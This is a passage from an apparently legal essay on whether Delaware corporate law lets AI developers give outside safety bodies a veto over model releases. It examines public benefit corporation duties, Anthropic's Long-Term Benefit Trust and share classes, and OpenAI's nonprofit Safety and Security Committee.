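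*The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a contract in which AI developers would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. The report concluded that directors could probably make this promise under Delaware law. Section 122(9) allows companies to donate to charity, and the business judgment rule would protect directors who thought the promise would earn goodwill from employees and the public. The expected cost would also be low when they signed, because such profits were unlikely.

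Part of this argument also applies to a safety veto. A board can justify the veto by the trust it earns the company, and can adopt it before anyone knows which model it will block. But the business judgment rule protects directors when they act within their powers, and the dispute here is over whether they have the power to give the panel a veto. A company that has promised to donate some of its profits still makes all its own product decisions.

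Agreements between AI developers and outside testers have been more modest. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, but the announcement did not mention a power to stop a release. No leading developer appears to have disclosed a contract that lets a private evaluator or auditor block a model. Developers rarely publish these contracts, though, so a few may contain stronger terms.

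## Does public-benefit status free directors to accept a veto?

A safety veto costs the AI company money whenever the panel uses it. Even if the company can lawfully grant one, its directors owe duties of care and loyalty when they recommend or sign it, and a stockholder could accuse them of giving away profits for the public's sake. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may give up some profit for the public, which makes a veto easier to justify. But PBC status changes the reasons directors may act on much more than it changes their powers.

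### Craigslist and the "Inc."

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may help the public only if doing so also helps the stockholders. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) applied that rule to the classified-ads site craigslist. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the company and ran most of it as a free service. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares and had launched a competing site. In January 2008 the two men, as directors, adopted a poison pill that in effect stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay.

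Chancellor William Chandler of the Court of Chancery cancelled the pill. He admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. Their duties included promoting the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. If they had been the only stockholders, nobody could have objected.

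Because a poison pill can protect directors at the stockholders' expense, Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny, which requires directors to prove that they acted reasonably. Newmark and Buckmaster held most of the votes, so they did not need the pill to keep their seats, but they made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture increased profits. Courts normally apply the business judgment rule to decisions such as raising wages or giving to charity, and accept any rational belief that stockholders will eventually benefit.

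In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Meta stockholder James McRitchie argued that the company's directors should do what is best for the economy as a whole, because most of Meta's investors own shares in many companies and lose money when Meta harms the rest of the economy. He cited internal research linking Instagram to teenagers' mental-health problems, and contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back shares in 2021.

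Laster dismissed the lawsuit because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company and must try to maximise its long-term value. He called harm to outsiders "a serious concern" but thought regulation could deal with it better than Delaware's corporate law. An investor therefore could not force an ordinary AI company to adopt a safety veto by showing that its models endanger hospitals.

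The ruling does not stop a board from choosing to reduce such dangers. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, calls the result unsurprising but criticizes the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on what boards may do voluntarily. If the invented company is an ordinary corporation, its directors can still defend the panel's veto as an investment. Hospitals and banks might pay more for models that independent experts have cleared, and a single disaster could bring lawsuits and strict new laws. Under the business judgment rule, a court would probably accept either reason.

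The same directors would be in legal trouble if their minutes recorded that they expected the veto to make stockholders poorer and wanted it anyway. They would also face enhanced scrutiny if they used the veto to defend against a takeover.

### Three interests instead of one

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, and the rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 362 requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines a benefit as a positive effect, or a "reduction of negative effects," on people or interests other than the stockholders. Making AI models less useful to hackers would qualify.

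Section 365(a) tells the board to manage the company in a way that balances:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute does not rank these interests or specify how much weight each should get. A board could hold back a model because it might help criminals attack hospitals, and another board with the same evidence could release it because hospitals need better defences.

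Section 365(b) protects both boards. A director's balancing decision satisfies the director's duties if it is "informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision. Under Section 365(c), a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of the rules on damages and legal costs, unless the charter says otherwise. If the charter has the usual clause excusing directors from damages for carelessness, that clause will therefore normally cover this failure too.

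The statute gives the hospitals much less. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A hospital that suffered an attack might have some other claim against the company, but it could not sue the directors for giving its safety too little weight. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance the competing interests.

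When Anthropic explained its structure, it said PBC status gives its board "legal latitude" to consider wider effects when deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It also acknowledged that this status does not make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to put the public's interests first.

### The developers that took the form

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are the two leading American developers with PBC status as of December 2026. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. They advised the company on its structure and describe PBC status as only its first step. OpenAI's charter lets directors consider only the company's mission when they decide safety questions.

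Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, gave up its benefit status. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation, but was no longer one by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. SpaceX now owns xAI.

Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, has ever become a public-benefit corporation. Google DeepMind's stated mission of building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity" sounds much like Anthropic's charter. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the two side by side and observes that all the leading AI companies claim to benefit humanity. But a sentence on a company's website does not change what its directors owe to stockholders. Google also put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, points out that those words had no legal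 force either.

Anthropic's wording has legal force, but it is broad enough to support almost any decision about a model. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns PBCs that a vague public benefit makes it harder to show whose interests the directors considered, and why. A charter that named preventing cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, would give directors a much clearer basis for defending a safety veto.

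### A student lender gives away vetoes

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or plan to be, according to the law firm Weil. But judges had said very little about PBC directors' duties until July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Cook decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a dispute over a company that had given investors a long list of vetoes.

MPower Financing lends money to international students. Its loan agreements required it to have $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was running short. Two lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its shares, offered to help in return for the right to convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Converting everything would raise the lenders' combined stake to almost 85%. They also wanted to choose seven directors, a majority of the board, and to veto new borrowing, mergers, charter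 changes, the hiring and firing of managers and any bankruptcy filing. A committee of three independent directors accepted these terms.

Other stockholders sued the committee, arguing that it had not looked hard enough for a better deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Cook ruled that this duty does not apply to a PBC's directors, because they must balance three interests and so cannot pursue the best price alone. He suggested that a court might still examine whether their balancing was reasonable, but he did not need to decide that.

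The safe harbour in Section 365(b) was enough to end the case. The stockholders admitted that the committee members had no conflict of interest. They challenged only the search for a better price, and did not properly allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. Cook read the "sound judgment" requirement as a ban on waste, or giving something away for essentially nothing, but MPower had received money it badly needed.

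Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe Section 365(b) as, in effect, a business judgment rule written into the statute. The section can also protect whoever receives a veto. The stockholders had accused the lenders of helping the directors breach their duties, and that claim failed because the directors had met those duties. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) emphasises this wider effect. At the AI company, the section could protect a nonprofit run by the panellists, or an investment fund that had negotiated the veto for them.

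MPower's stockholders challenged how carefully the directors had acted, and do not seem to have argued that the board lacked the power to grant the vetoes. Section 122(18) might have defeated that argument because the lenders were also stockholders, whereas the safety panellists own no shares. Cooley adds that MPower won because of omissions in the stockholders' complaint, and that the company's records had not proved that any balancing took place. Someone challenging a safety veto would probably ask for the board minutes before suing.

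The ruling does weaken one argument against binding promises. In QVC and Omnicare, boards had made promises that obstructed a much better offer for the stockholders. A PBC's directors do not breach their duties merely by passing up the highest price, so a promise to a safety panel should conflict with those duties less often. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who gives Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example of the situation PBC status is meant to avoid. In his view, Twitter's directors would have had to accept such a high offer even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run the site.

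The Delaware Supreme Court decided Quickturn on the board's power under Section 141(a). Under Section 361, a PBC remains subject to the rest of the corporation statute except where the PBC rules differ. Those rules do not remove the board's authority to manage the company or mention a veto for outsiders.

### Who does the balancing?

Public-benefit status may even create a new objection to the veto. The five panellists have been asked to consider only safety, not what a delay would cost the stockholders, and they have not seen the sales forecasts. If the AI company is a PBC and the panel blocks a model, an investor could argue that nobody has balanced the three interests.

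Section 365(a) supports this argument because it says that "the board of directors shall manage or direct" the company in a balanced way. The safe harbour likewise protects a "director's decision", and the panellists are not directors. Fried and Reiter's objection to self-appointed guardians also supports the argument.

The investor could go further and argue that a PBC has less freedom than an ordinary company to give its panel a veto. Section 365(a) does not repeat the exception for charter provisions in Section 141(a), and the PBC rules apply where they differ from the rest of the statute. That would be a strange result for a form designed to help companies pursue a public benefit.

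The company's lawyers would answer that the directors did their balancing when they adopted the veto. They considered possible lost sales, the danger to hospitals and the benefit named in the charter, and decided that an independent check was the best way to account for all three. Section 365(a) requires the board to manage "in a manner that balances" the interests, which could describe how it runs the company over time, and does not expressly require the directors to repeat the balancing before every product launch.

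Companies already make commitments like this. A coffee company with PBC status might promise to buy beans only from farms that an outside organisation has certified. Its directors would weigh the higher cost once, not each time a farm failed an inspection. Section 366 of the PBC rules also provides for some outside involvement. It requires the company to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and allows the charter to require regular certification by a third party.

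The comparison is imperfect. A certifier under Section 366 assesses the company's performance, but the section does not let it block the company's actions. The coffee company's board could also drop its promise if prices doubled, whereas the AI company's board could not release a blocked model. In Omnicare, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors' duties continued after they had signed a binding deal, and the duty to balance presumably continues as well.

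The company's argument is therefore a convincing defence of the directors who adopted the veto. Their decision plainly involved the three interests, so Section 365(b) should protect them if they were informed and had no conflict. The argument is less convincing as a reason the veto must bind the board years later, when the directors have new information and believe the balance has changed.

This weakness matters most if the veto is in a contract. Section 122(18) overrides Section 141(a) by name but does not mention Section 365(a), so an investor could try to use that section, the PBC rule, to attack a contract that the 2024 law was supposed to protect. The company would reply that, under the 2024 law, a restriction is not unlawful merely because another provision authorises the board to take the restricted action. The investor would answer that Section 365(a) also prescribes how the board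 must act.

A veto in the charter is easier to defend. Section 141(a) lets the charter reassign duties "imposed upon the board of directors by this chapter", and the PBC rules are in the same chapter of the Delaware Code. A charter therefore appears able to give the duty to balance to somebody else. In *McRitchie*, Laster also treated the PBC rules as a sign of what charters may do under Section 141(a), since both can change a board's duties.

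If the charter moved the release decision to the panel, though, the panellists might have to take on the balancing too. The virologist and the computer-security researcher would have to weigh lost profits against the danger of an attack, which is not why the company chose them. The company could avoid this with the other kind of charter clause, which limits what the company may do and leaves the board to balance the interests within that limit. A PBC's directors already work within limits set by export controls and product-safety laws, and nobody thinks those laws stop them from balancing. A court might be less comfortable with a limit that five outsiders can change by vote, and no Delaware court appears to have considered one.

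An ordinary corporation whose charter allowed it to release only models its panel had not blocked would be more tightly bound than a PBC that named safe AI development as its public benefit. A PBC's directors weigh that benefit against other interests, and they may decide that the other interests matter more in a particular case. Laster explained in *McRitchie* that a narrow statement of the company's purpose is stronger, because the company then lacks the power to act outside it.

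### A release worth $2 billion

Suppose the model the panel has blocked would earn the company $2 billion in profit if nothing went wrong. The company's engineers think there is a 5% chance that criminals would use it in an attack causing $60 billion of damage. The company would bear $10 billion of that in compensation and lost business, and hospitals, patients and insurers would bear the rest. The expected cost of an attack is $500 million for the company and $3 billion in total. Leaving aside the model's benefits to its users, a release looks profitable for the stockholders but harmful overall.

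An investor might sue to force the model's release and to make the directors pay damages for the delay. If the company is an ordinary corporation, the court would first ask whether the company had the power to give the panel a veto, and whether it did so through a charter provision, a special share or a valid contract. If not, the veto would be invalid, however good the intentions behind it.

The court would then ask why the directors adopted the veto and why they are respecting it now. On the engineers' figures, stockholders can expect to lose $1.5 billion from the panel's refusal. The directors could reply that they adopted the veto to win customers' trust over many years, and that breaking it once would destroy that trust. A court applying the business judgment rule would not check whether the trust was worth more than the loss. But directors who said that they cared more about the hospitals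 than about the stockholders would be making an argument much like Newmark and Buckmaster's.

If the company is a PBC, the court would still first ask whether the company had the power to grant the veto. It would have to consider the extra argument based on Section 365(a), but PBC status would not validate a veto that the company had no power to grant. The questions about the directors' conduct would be easier for them to answer. The court would ask whether they informed themselves about the stockholders, the people affected and the stated public benefit, whether any of them had a conflict of interest, and whether the company got anything in return for the veto.

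These directors could say openly that they put avoiding $3 billion of expected harm ahead of $2 billion in profit, without pretending that every safety measure pays for itself. The loss is large, but it would not count as waste if the veto made the company's models safer or its promises more believable. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a PBC comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Section 365(b) gives directors good legal protection if they pursue the benefit anyway.

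The safe harbour would also protect a PBC's directors if they rejected the panel's objection. Without a binding veto, they could study the objection, decide that the profits and the model's benefits to its users mattered more, and release the model.

The wider range of permitted reasons can even help a board escape a veto. The directors of an ordinary company would have to argue that their duty to stockholders compels them to release the model, perhaps because the company will otherwise go bankrupt. A PBC's directors could also argue that hospitals urgently need the model to defend themselves. If the panel had blocked the model because it endangered other hospitals, both sides would be relying on the same public benefit.

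## Is the power to choose directors as good as a veto? Anthropic's trust

A company can avoid most of the legal trouble over vetoes by letting an outside body choose its directors instead. Anthropic does this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of outsiders who can elect a majority of the company's board. The trustees cannot forbid the release of a model. If they think a planned release is dangerous, they have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace some directors with people who might stop it.

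### Electing the people who decide

Section 141(a) requires the board to manage the company but does not specify who elects the board. A charter can let the holder of a special share elect directors without having any real claim on the company's profits, as Giant Food's did. Giant Food's special share elected one director in five, while Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, but Section 141(d) does not limit how many directors such a holder can elect.

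Unlike the invented company's five panellists, directors see the sales forecasts as well as the safety tests, so they can do the balancing that the law requires of a public benefit corporation's board. They also have clearer legal protection than the panellists, so a virologist who refused a seat on the safety panel for fear of lawsuits might accept one on the board.

In return, the outside body gives up the final decision. A director elected by the trust owes duties to the corporation and all its stockholders, and under Abercrombie the trustees could not make that director promise to vote as they decided. When Anthropic launched the trust, it wrote that most of the company's directors would eventually be accountable "to the Trust as well as to stockholders". In practice, this means the trustees can remove those directors or choose someone else next time. A director who has studied a model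 and honestly believes the company should release it ought to vote that way, even if every trustee disagrees.

### A trust without beneficiaries

An early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's 2021 Series A funding documents. It was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it with lawyers and academics, who also looked for weaknesses. In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

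In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, such as the founder's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The LTBT is a *purpose trust*, which Delaware law allows to pursue a goal without beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. According to Morley and colleagues, who advised Anthropic on the design, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. They do not mention a similar right for members of the public, although the trust exists largely for the public's sake.

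Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. Another was Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The trustees hold no Anthropic stock of their own.

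In October 2026 the trust had four members and a vacancy. The seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Keeping trustees from owning stock does less for their independence if they can move straight into a senior job at the company, though Cuéllar may have been a demanding trustee.

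At first, the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. By October 2026, the board had seven seats, and the trust could elect directors to four of them.

The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), based on a reading of the charter shortly before the company went public, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An earlier version of the charter set the notice period for such a share transfer at five calendar days. The first example covers a gap in the invented company's charter clause, which did not stop the company from selling a blocked model to an unrelated buyer. But an ordinary launch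 probably does not count as a transfer, since customers use Claude over the internet and never receive a copy of the model. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors, but no right to refuse.

### Two special shares

Anthropic became a public company in November 2026. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission three days before the closing, describes the five classes of stock the company now has.

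| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
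| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share gives Anthropic's seven founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, control of ordinary stockholder votes. Any four of them can decide how to cast the share's votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg also quotes the company's warning that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

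The founders' 50.1% does not count in the election of the trust's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the two powers should not be added together because they are not shares of the same vote. On a board of seven, the trust picks four directors and the founders can normally decide who gets the other three seats. If Anthropic put a merger to its stockholders, the founders could decide the result and the trust would have no general right to vote.

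The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust could still choose most of the board long after the founders have left. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until then, and the trust to run it afterwards.

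### Who can overrule the trustees?

The trust has never been completely secure against stockholders. In 2023, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities were to grow as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues also listed two ways to change the trust with the trustees' consent. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or they could agree on one with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. The time limit on agreements with the directors makes sense, because after that point the trustees would have had great influence over both parties.

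Earlier accounts put the supermajority needed to overrule the trustees at 85%. But loops read the charter in October 2026 and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

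The charter's silence would not have protected the trustees if stockholders could rewrite the trust agreement. They could have left the Class T share exactly as it was and changed who voted it, or on what terms. This route would also avoid the separate class vote that Section 242 requires for charter amendments. (Morley and colleagues had described the charter and the trust agreement as following the same amendment rules, so Anthropic may have rewritten this part of its charter after 2023.)

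For its public offering, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The prospectus summary says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. It also restricts the employees' Class E stock to "certain limited matters" without listing them. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why employees need a separate class of voting stock with no financial value.

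The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic in December 2026. It predates the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E stock. If the company had carried the old threshold over to general stockholder votes, the founders, with their 50.1%, would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it. Public investors could not have reached it without the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need the employees' support instead.

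The difficulty of an override depends on how many employees have to agree. Popular founders might easily win a bare majority, but a very high threshold could make an override almost impossible. Anthropic's employees may also be more cautious than its investors, since many join for its stated mission. But employees often own ordinary shares too, so a long delay to a profitable model would cost them money. Employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so an engineer who resigned over safety and joined another AI company would no longer have a vote.

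OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, so they had to threaten to leave to make the directors give way. Anthropic's employees and founders appear to have a lawful way to get the same result without anyone resigning. That makes a sudden collapse less likely, but it also gives the trustees a reason to avoid a confrontation they expect to lose.

Fried and Reiter welcomed the earlier removal mechanism because it protected investors from guardians who went too far. Their argument applies less well to the new arrangement if the power to overrule the trust has moved to the founders and employees. The founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

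### Two weeks before a launch

Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a model in two weeks, and tests of the model raise the same worry about hospital networks as at the invented company. The managers think the safeguards are good enough, but the trustees disagree.

The trustees first have to find out about the tests. Their right to advance notice may not cover an ordinary launch, so they would have to hear about it from the company or the directors they elected, or ask about it themselves. Kahn reports that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, so they might well hear about a contested model early. Under an agreement with the company, they can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose.

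The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work that would clearly cost far more than it was worth. Neither reason seems to justify withholding a report on a model's hacking ability. The agreement covers resources as well as information, so the trustees could perhaps also ask for money to have outside experts repeat the tests, but the experts might need more than two weeks.

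If the managers reject the trustees' advice, the trustees must turn to the board. Managers normally launch products without a board vote, so somebody has to bring the question to the board and a majority has to vote to stop the release. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could do this on their own.

In early October 2026, the directors elected by the trust could not have blocked the release on their own. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If the directors had split along those lines, he could have let the release go ahead. The tie-break was valid because Anthropic had put it in the charter, which the partners in the latex-glove company had failed to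 do with theirs.

Suppose all four seats are filled, but one of the trust's directors sides with the managers. The trustees can remove that director and elect another. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent instead of holding a meeting, so the only holder of a class of stock may be able to replace a director within a day. Finding someone suitable takes longer, as the empty seat shows. Trustees who wanted to influence a launch two weeks away would need a candidate ready.

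Before voting against the release, the new director would have to meet the duty of care by reading the test results, questioning the engineers and asking what a delay would cost. The director might then decide that the managers were right, leaving the trustees with even less time. If the trustees kept replacing directors until four opposed the release, a stockholder could argue that the trust was controlling the company and had taken on fiduciary duties of its own.

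Delay therefore blocks a launch at the invented company, where the panel's objection stands until the panel changes its mind. At Anthropic, delay lets the launch go ahead, because enough directors must intervene in time to stop it. They could still withdraw the model afterwards, because it runs on servers that the company or its partners control, but an attacker might need only a few days' access.

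Over several years, however, the trust has much broader power than a safety panel that could only block releases. The directors it elects can dismiss the chief executive, rewrite the company's safety rules, or refuse to pay for a larger model before anybody trains it. Managers who know that the trust can change the board may also test their models more carefully from the start. Anthropic gave a similar example in 2023, saying that the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reasons to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market.

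The power to choose directors gives the trustees less control over a single release than a binding veto would. Their strongest response to one dangerous model is to change the company's leadership, and they may reasonably hesitate to do that over a launch that other experts consider safe. A veto would let them stop the model without replacing anyone.

### A modest experiment

Morley and colleagues call the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and never presented it as a veto. They defend it as a compromise, because the trustees need enough independence to resist commercial pressure but must also know the company well and answer to somebody. One-year terms let the trustees regularly reconsider one another's membership, and their right to information helps them judge what the company is doing. The stockholders' failsafe protects investors if the trustees behave badly, while the rising threshold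 was supposed to make the trust harder to undo as AI became more powerful.

This is a reasonable way to test an unfamiliar design, and Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it was not yet ready to recommend the trust as an example for others. The argument depends partly on the founders' belief that safety and commercial success usually go together. If they do, the directors will seldom have to choose between them, and a trust that works slowly through appointments may be enough. A veto is most useful when the two conflict over a particular model.

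Critics have doubted whether the trust could win such a conflict. Before Anthropic published the trust agreement, Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the public could not check the details. He thought Anthropic had not shown that the trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like". Another critic, loops, worried that the trust seemed to be party to a private voting agreement that might restrict whom it could appoint.

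The public filing resolves much of the complaint about secrecy. It also narrows the more important complaint, that stockholders could override the trust, because public investors now have too few votes to do so by themselves in an ordinary stockholder vote. That should reassure anyone who feared that they would abolish the trust after a bad quarter. But if Mowshowitz is right, the trust still cannot resist the founders and employees for long if they act together. This matters for safety decisions because the managers and engineers who built a model are the people most likely to want a disputed release.

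Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The backgrounds of the four trustees in office in October 2026 support his description. Neil Buddy Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national-security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist. Fontaine and Stubbs have experience relevant to some of the dangers of AI, but unlike Christiano, none of the four is known mainly for AI safety research. Trustees may not need to understand every test to pick directors, but they would need that knowledge, or advisers who had it, to recognise a dangerous launch in time to act.

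Some descriptions overstate the trust's resemblance to the invented panel. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. The article appeared four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement. According to Popular AI, that filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both accounts can be correct only if the trustees block decisions through the directors they elect.

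The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita has been sceptical of such structures since 2023. Shortly before the public offering, he and Frazier (2026) discussed what would make safety commitments last "even when in stark tension with profit" on a Lawfare podcast episode, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Anthropic's share structure addresses one source of that tension because public investors cannot vote out directors who delay a model. According to Lichtenberg, the founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which reduces their personal gain from a release. But the company still needs money for computing power, and its employees still own shares whose price may depend on the next model.

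Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the trust affects releases. Anthropic (2026) calls it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and the company's public-benefit report for 2026 ends with a commentary from the trustees. The trust's appointments are also public, such as its choice of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director in April 2026. But a trustee may persuade an executive to delay a launch privately, leaving no public record, whereas the invented company's panel would have to put its objection in writing.

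## Does OpenAI's nonprofit committee hold a real veto?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can refuse a model directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to change the board to stop one. The SSC sits outside the company that owns the models, OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. It is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group. The committee's power has a firmer legal basis than the invented company could give its panel through a service contract. It is less clear whether the committee is really an outsider, because most of the people who govern the nonprofit also govern the company.

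### A bargain with two attorneys general

By late 2024 OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional company structure. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* describes a $6.6 billion funding round that would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted. OpenAI's first plan, published that December, would have given the nonprofit no control over the business and left it to run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

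The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and for OpenAI that means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) puts it. Both officials pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan, in return for about twenty commitments, which the California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a memorandum with OpenAI. (Delaware's financial adviser for the review was Moelis & Company, the bank whose founder's approval rights were then before the state's courts.)

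The nonprofit came out with less than it had before. Until 2025 it controlled the whole business, and its directors used that control when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The company's own board now makes the ordinary commercial decisions. The nonprofit's remaining powers have several different legal foundations:

| Power or duty | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | The company's charter, through Class N stock |
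| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's charter |
| The SSC approves the company's safety-related actions | A contract between the company and a stockholder |
| The SSC's members serve the mission and the public | Charity law |
| The nonprofit notifies the attorneys general of certain changes | Agreements with the two states |

### Class N stock

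The Foundation's Class N stock works much like Anthropic's Class T, except that its holder appoints the whole board instead of a majority. The Foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, cites a charter provision that lets stockholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

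Investors would find it hard to use this power to remove a director. The Foundation owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, so if it voted against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have had to vote in favour. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, so the removal would then have failed without its support. Even if investors removed a director, they could not choose the replacement. But the Foundation's percentage falls as the company issues new shares, and may have fallen to about 22% after a fundraising round in March 2026.

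The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the part of its charter that states its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors. The limit on asset sales addresses a gap in the invented company's charter clause. If the SSC blocked an important model, OpenAI's managers probably could not get around the refusal by selling the model to an outside buyer.

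These powers are in the charter, where Quickturn said limits on a board belong, but none of them lets the Foundation refuse a particular release.

### Only the mission

In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would owe no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changed the default rules. The charter now changes those rules, but only for decisions about safety and security. In these decisions, the directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also applies when they respond to a decision by the SSC.

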